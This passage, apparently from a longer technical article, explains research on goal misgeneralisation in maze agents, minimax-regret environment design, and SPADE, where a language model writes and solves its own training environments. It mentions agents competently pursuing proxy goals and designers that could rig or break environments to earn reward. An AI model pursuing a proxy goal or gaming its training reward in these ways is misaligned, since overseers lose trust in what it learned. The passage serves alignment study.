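The theorem shows only that training can produce the wrong goal. Whether it does depends partly on which goal is easier to learn. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later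 to go straight to the cheese. Their theory predicts this progression from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. When separating levels are rare, an agent gains little average return from the final step.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour. Given a choice between new objects, the agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so a proxy learned early may be hard to remove later.

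### Why minimax regret rules it out

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return after deployment is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels that nature could have chosen in training.

In this model, the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. The minimax regret is therefore zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that value has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most ε.

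This is the trivial kind of regret game, in which one policy is optimal everywhere and neither player needs to randomise. If training were perfect, maximising average return would also work, because an optimal policy is optimal in every level that has a positive probability in training. But when training is imperfect, a policy with average training regret ε can have average regret as high as ε/α in the separating levels. With α = 0.0001, guaranteeing that this stays below 0.1 would require an average return within 0.00001 of the maximum.

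However, using the same ε for both objectives favours minimax regret, because getting the worst-case regret down to 0.01 is harder than getting the average that low. The theorem doesn't show that training can achieve this worst-case bound.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Any policy that is within ε of optimal for every possible mixture of levels has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, even if it was trained by another method.

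### Three approximate versions of the criterion

The theorem allows the agent to fall short of the minimum but assumes that nature finds the worst case exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this version with two others in which nature can also make errors:

- **Exact worst case.** The agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, and nature finds the true maximum for every policy. The agent's average return after deployment is at most ε below the best possible.
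- **Approximate equilibrium.** Nature chooses a distribution of levels. The agent's regret is within ε of the lowest possible against that distribution, and the distribution causes regret within δ of the highest possible for the agent's policy. The shortfall after deployment is at most ε + δ.
- **Approximate replies.** A fixed rule gives nature's reply to each policy, and every reply causes regret within η of the maximum for that policy. The agent chooses a policy whose regret against nature's reply is within ε of the lowest possible. The shortfall is at most ε + η.

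The equilibrium version gives the general 2ε bound when the two errors are equal. In this version, the players choose simultaneously, and nature's distribution only has to be good against the agent's final policy. In the version with replies, nature sees the policy before choosing levels, and the definition requires a good reply to every policy, but the proof of the bound uses this accuracy only for the agent's final policy. Both guarantees therefore depend crucially on whether nature can find the worst levels for the policy that training produces.

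Nature's error can be large without anyone noticing. Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner and nature produces only mazes with the cheese there. The mouse has zero regret, so ε is 0. But nature could raise the regret to 1 by moving the cheese, so δ is 1 and the guarantee is useless.

If there are finitely many levels, states and actions, the three versions become equivalent as their errors approach zero. For instance, any policy that satisfies the exact version with error ε also satisfies the equilibrium version with both of its errors equal to ε.

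### Tests in three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted three tasks from Langosco and colleagues to 13-by-13 mazes. The last column shows roughly what share of separating levels an agent trained on random levels needed to learn the intended goal.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10 per cent |
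| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1 per cent |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 per cent |

They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent as baselines, and tested each agent on 256 levels from the separating generator. When the share was below those in the table, agents trained on random levels still did well on ordinary levels. In separating levels, these agents pursued the proxy competently, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

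For regret-based training, they used the replay methods PLR and ACCEL. In the main tests, ACCEL's random changes could move walls and objects but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one. Each method used one of two regret estimates. One subtracted the agent's current average return from the highest return it had achieved in that level. The other replaced that highest return with the true optimum, which a program calculated for each maze. In the key mazes, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

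In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1 per cent of levels separated the goals, while random training needed 10 per cent. ACCEL with the true optimum learned the intended goal in all three tasks, even at 0.001 per cent. At that rate, a run on the cheese mazes draws only about 16 levels that separate the goals from the generator, assuming one new level for each of the 256 parallel environments in a batch. Random training draws about as many but uses each one once, while ACCEL can keep them and make similar levels.

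The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run, but computing time alone doesn't explain the difference in results. In the dish mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended random training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. The longer training gradually corrected the policy's goal when 0.1 per cent of levels were separating. When the share was lower, random training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

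The dish results also depend on a bias that the researchers introduced. They showed the agent the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's position in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had one channel, even random training was fairly robust with only a small share of separating levels. Adding channels for the dish made random training much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

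Regret-based training still failed in several cases:

- Each method had trouble when separating levels were rare enough, except ACCEL with the true optimum, which failed only when there were none.
- PLR with the estimated optimum was the least robust regret-based method overall.
- In the key mazes, ACCEL with the estimated optimum did worse than random training. With only three chests, an agent rarely does well by chance, so its best return so far can be far below the true optimum and the measured regret too low. ACCEL's ability to copy levels then appeared to make the problem worse.
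- Some agents that usually found the cheese had blind spots, meaning particular cheese positions where they still failed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of nature that minimised the agent's return. In the corner mazes, for most training mixtures, about 80 per cent of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary generated levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

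### What the guarantee depends on

Nature has to be able to produce the separating levels. When the original generator produced none, the main version of ACCEL couldn't create any either, and its agents learned the proxy. A variant that could put the cheese anywhere prevented this, even when the original generator always put the cheese in the corner. The developer therefore doesn't have to know that the corner is a proxy, as long as nature can move the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding rare levels with high regret, which would make nature stronger as the agents improve.

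Nature also needs good estimates of regret, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes estimating regret as still a fundamental challenge. The score that Mead and colleagues developed gives credit for promising partial progress, which might help in the key mazes. But their tests measured how many mazes agents solved, not which goal the agents had learned.

The reward has to be correct in the separating levels too. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high measured regret, so nature will choose these levels more often, which trains the mouse to go to the corner instead. Regret-based training could make such errors more harmful because it concentrates on rare levels that developers may never have checked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward and suggest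 that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in these levels.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, because the bound grows by the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest regret achievable on the deployment levels. If training includes the hidden-goal corridors, where a regret of 0.5 is unavoidable, a minimax regret policy can still fall short by up to 0.5 in ordinary mazes after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest fixing this with a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

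Even accurate regret doesn't distinguish a missed opportunity from actual harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. They judge how catastrophic a loss is by how far performance falls from that baseline towards the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences. This can change which level looks worst:

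| Level | Best return | Return without the agent | Agent's return | Regret | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Gain of 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Loss of 3 |

Nature would train the agent on level A, although the agent does harm only in level B. Very low regret does limit harm if the agent can always match the baseline of not being deployed, for example by doing nothing. The best possible return is then at least as high as the baseline, so a policy with a worst-case regret of ε can fall at most ε below the baseline. A moderate worst-case regret, such as the 5 in this example, leaves room for serious harm.

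## Language models that write their own training environments

The mouse in the last section learned the right goal only when nature could move the cheese, and a developer had decided in advance what nature could move. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) loosens this limit by letting a language model write each environment as a Python program, such as a puzzle, a simulated laboratory or a set of banking tools. The same model then learns to solve the environments it has written.

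In SPADE, the model acts as nature when it designs environments and as the agent when it solves them. PAIRED needed a second agent to estimate the best achievable return. SPADE instead has the designer write a hint for each environment, and it estimates regret as how much better the solver does with the hint than without it.

### The training loop

An environment consists mainly of two functions. The first starts an episode and describes the situation. The second takes the solver's action, updates a partly hidden state, and returns a new description and a reward. In one late example, the solver heats, expands and cools a gas in a laboratory without being told the gas's properties.

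In the version that trains on games, the loop runs as follows:

1. The designer writes 24 games. For each, it reads a document drawn at random from 15,000 maths and science texts. It also sees examples of its earlier games that had high regret.
2. A program discards games that don't run.
3. In a separate call, the designer reads the code of each game and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions ask for the key insight and forbid giving the exact answer.
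4. The solver plays each game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the solver on its plays without the hint. It also trains the designer, using a reward that depends partly on the difference between the two average returns.

The solver trains on the same games for four rounds before the designer replaces them. Both kinds of training update the same weights.

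### When the hint gap equals regret

Write r(e) for the solver's average return in environment e, r(e | h) for its average with the hint, and V(e) for the best achievable return. The hint gap is r(e | h) − r(e), and true regret is V(e) − r(e). Therefore

hint gap = true regret − [V(e) − r(e | h)].

The bracketed term is the return the solver still loses after reading the hint. The hint gap equals the true regret only if the hint brings the solver to the optimal return. In one game about audio, the hint narrowed the range of settings to try and raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65. If a return of 1 was possible, the true regret was 0.70, and the hint gap of 0.35 was half of it.

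| Case | Best return | Without hint | With hint | Hint gap | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint leads to the optimum | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hint helps a little | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hint is useless | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hint misleads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Solver has mastered the game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody can win | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One advantage of a hint over PAIRED's antagonist is that the hint can change with the environment. In the corridor with a hidden goal, the antagonist has to guess, but a hint could give the correct side each time. The gap would then equal the true regret of 0.5.

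With only 16 plays of each kind, the estimate is also noisy. If the solver wins half the time with or without the hint, the measured gap still has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Liu and colleagues replace negative gaps with zero, so a useless hint in such a game scores about 0.07 on average.

During training, the average gap stayed positive only for the largest of the three models, which has 30 billion parameters. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it fell below zero for long stretches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise and to hints that misled the solver.

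*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much regret hints can reveal. Nine leading models wrote 90 environments with hints and played all of them. After the models had revised their environments once, they succeeded in 78.5 per cent of attempts without the hint, and hints added 13.4 percentage points. If every attempt was winnable, average regret without the hint was 21.5 points, and the gain from hints accounted for about three fifths of it.

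Hints from the strongest models also turned 17.7 per cent of the weakest models' successes into failures. These hints tended to state a mechanism and leave the solver to derive the moves. SPADE avoids the mismatch between a strong author and a weak solver by using the same model for both, but that model may not know enough to write a good hint.

### What the designer's reward contains

The hint gap makes up less than half of the designer's reward:

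0.4 × (scaled hint gap) + 0.6 × (difficulty score).

The difficulty score is 1 if the solver wins between 40 and 60 per cent of its plays without the hint, and it falls gradually to 0 at 15 and 85 per cent. Liu and colleagues divide the hint gap by 0.15 and keep the result between 0 and 1, so any gap above 0.15 counts the same. The table applies these rules to three invented games.

| Game | Win rate without hint | Hint gap | Scaled gap | Difficulty score | Designer's reward |
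|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible without the hint, easy with it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Even odds, and the hint helps | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The designer therefore gets a higher reward for a coin toss, where regret is zero, than for the game with the highest possible regret. Scoring levels by learnability has the same weakness.

The difficulty score makes practical sense because the training method compares the solver's attempts at the same game with one another, and the solver learns nothing if they all fail equally. But a designer rewarded with this score isn't maximising regret, and the two roles aren't playing a zero-sum regret game.

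### Broken and rigged environments

A designer rewarded for the solver's failures could write impossible games, much as the maze builder walled in the goal. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that task writers with such a reward often produce ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and it rewards them only for tasks that pass a validity check. In SPADE, an impossible game has no hint gap and a difficulty score of 0, so the designer gets no reward for it.

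Liu and colleagues also filter the games with a program that starts each one and tries a few actions. This test doesn't establish that the game can be won. The designer gets up to five attempts to write a game that works. About 85 per cent of the games ran exactly as written, and most of the others had formatting errors that software could repair.

Tool-use tasks, where the solver carries out a user's instructions by calling simulated software tools, go through two further checks. One rejects tasks whose success tests crash at the start. In the other, a language model looks for instructions that the solver can't complete or that are already complete before the solver acts.

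Some errors still get through. In one banking task, the user asks the solver to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the success test only verifies that the solver paid the invoice, so a solver could use the wrong account and still get full reward. Neither a hint gap nor a win rate would reveal this mistake.

The designer could also rig a game by hiding an arbitrary password in the code and almost giving it away in the hint. The gap would be large, but the solver would learn nothing useful. The instructions discourage this, and the difficulty score limits the reward to 0.4 if the solver never wins without the hint.

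Filtering may matter more than the choice of reward. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a strict filter on self-generated tasks kept training stable with every reward tested, and none of the rewards kept it stable without the filter.

The designer can also keep writing the same game. It wrote 41 rotating mazes in a row without the random documents, but its games stayed varied for the whole run when it was given them.

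### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler game, in which the designer's payoff is the hint gap alone. The designer chooses a distribution over a finite set of environments, and the solver chooses one policy. There are three assumptions:

- Every environment the designer can choose is valid.
- The hint brings every policy to the best achievable return, V(e), in every environment.
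- For any policy that uses hints, some policy does equally well in all environments without them.

According to the theorem, in every pure Nash equilibrium the solver has zero regret in every valid environment. The equilibrium counts as pure even though the designer chooses a distribution, which earlier sections called a mixed strategy.

The last two assumptions imply that one policy is optimal in every environment. The solver could switch to that policy, so at equilibrium it must already have zero regret in every environment to which the designer gives positive probability. The designer's payoff is therefore zero. If the solver had positive regret in any other environment, the designer could gain by moving all its probability there. No such gain is possible at equilibrium, so the solver has zero regret in every environment.

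As in the cheese mazes, a policy that is optimal everywhere makes the minimax regret zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover games in which the agent can't avoid some regret, such as the corridor with a hidden goal or the route problem at the start.

The assumption about hints is also stronger than anything seen in training. It requires a perfect hint for every policy, including one that ignores hints, and the theorem assumes the designer doesn't choose hints strategically. The reward used in training also changes the equilibrium, because the designer could still earn 0.6 by writing games of chance once the solver was optimal everywhere.

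Like PAIRED's theorem, this one doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. SPADE's shared weights widen the gap between theory and training, because an update that improves the designer can also change how the solver plays. The roles also share the model's limits. If the model doesn't know a technique, it is unlikely to write a game that requires it or a hint that explains it, although a document may supply the idea.

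### Results on reasoning and tool use

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on eight benchmarks that weren't used in training. The benchmarks are two sets of competition maths problems, one of graduate-level science questions, one of programming problems and four of procedurally generated puzzles. The table shows average scores. The first baseline trains on a fixed set of games that the same model wrote beforehand. The second, RLVE, trains on 400 human-designed environments with adjustable difficulty.

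| Model size | Before training | Fixed set | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE beat RLVE by an average of 5.3 points with the 30-billion-parameter model, but by less than 2 points with the smaller models. The margin was wider with the largest model partly because RLVE made that model worse at competition maths. RLVE did better than SPADE on both maths tests with the two smaller models.

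Most of SPADE's gain was on the four puzzle benchmarks, which are closest to the training games. The largest model improved by an average of 13.2 points on those and 2.9 on the other four.

In a separate run on tool-use tasks, the same model's scores rose from 49.0 to 54.7 on BFCL, from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench and from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent. These gains are weaker evidence for adaptive design, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a fixed-environment baseline for tool use. They compared SPADE with published scores from systems that had different training data and test conditions.

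### Which parts of the method helped

The ablations used games and the largest model. For each version, Liu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest average score on the eight benchmarks. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores tends to inflate the results, but they did this for every version.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Different designer reward, without hints | 55.9 |
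| No random documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| Fixed games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Model before training | 50.2 |
| No memory and no designer training | 40.5 |

The clearest evidence for training the designer comes from the two versions without memory, which differ only in whether the designer learns. Their scores are 12.7 points apart.

The evidence for the hint gap is weaker. The alternative reward measured how far the solver's return in a game was from its recent average for that skill, so it could give the same score to a game the solver always won and one it always lost. Training with it still achieved about 70 per cent of SPADE's gain. This comparison replaced the whole reward, including the difficulty score, so the remaining 2.4 points can't all be credited to the hint gap. Testing a version with only the difficulty score would have separated their effects.

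An earlier paper suggests that such a version might do reasonably well. In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) also trained one model to write and solve environments, but they used no hints and rewarded the model for writing environments that were valid, novel and suitably difficult. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 72.4 to 74.8 on a different set of eight benchmarks.

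Jin and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on environments by different authors, and it tended to improve more with those where hints had helped it more. This is some evidence that the hint gap can help identify useful training material, even where it is a poor estimate of regret.

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, question whether environments should depend on the learner's attempts. They argue that failures become rare as the learner improves and reveal weaknesses only in situations it already reaches. Their method makes existing tasks harder without using the learner's attempts. It raised two models' scores on a test of command-line work by 14.4 and 18.0 points, and did better than methods that wrote new tasks from the learner's failures. But it still used the learner's success rate to decide when to move on to harder tasks, so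 the results aren't evidence against adapting the order of training to the learner.

### Did worst-case regret fall?

SPADE's experiments do not measure worst-case regret. The benchmark scores are averages, and a model's average can improve even if it does just as badly in its worst environment.

The training records don't settle the question either. The share of games that the solver won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time rose from 16 to 31 per cent, and its overall win rate rose from 30 to 62 per cent. These figures show that the designer got better at writing games of suitable difficulty. But the games changed throughout training, so the figures don't measure how regret changed in any fixed set of environments.

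A falling hint gap would also be hard to interpret, because the hints could have become worse. At 30 billion parameters, the gap stayed positive throughout, whereas it would be zero at the theorem's equilibrium.

A better test would resemble the one suggested for the ranger patrols. Researchers could run the same new search for bad environments against the solver before and after training, and use a separately trained solver to estimate the best return in each environment.
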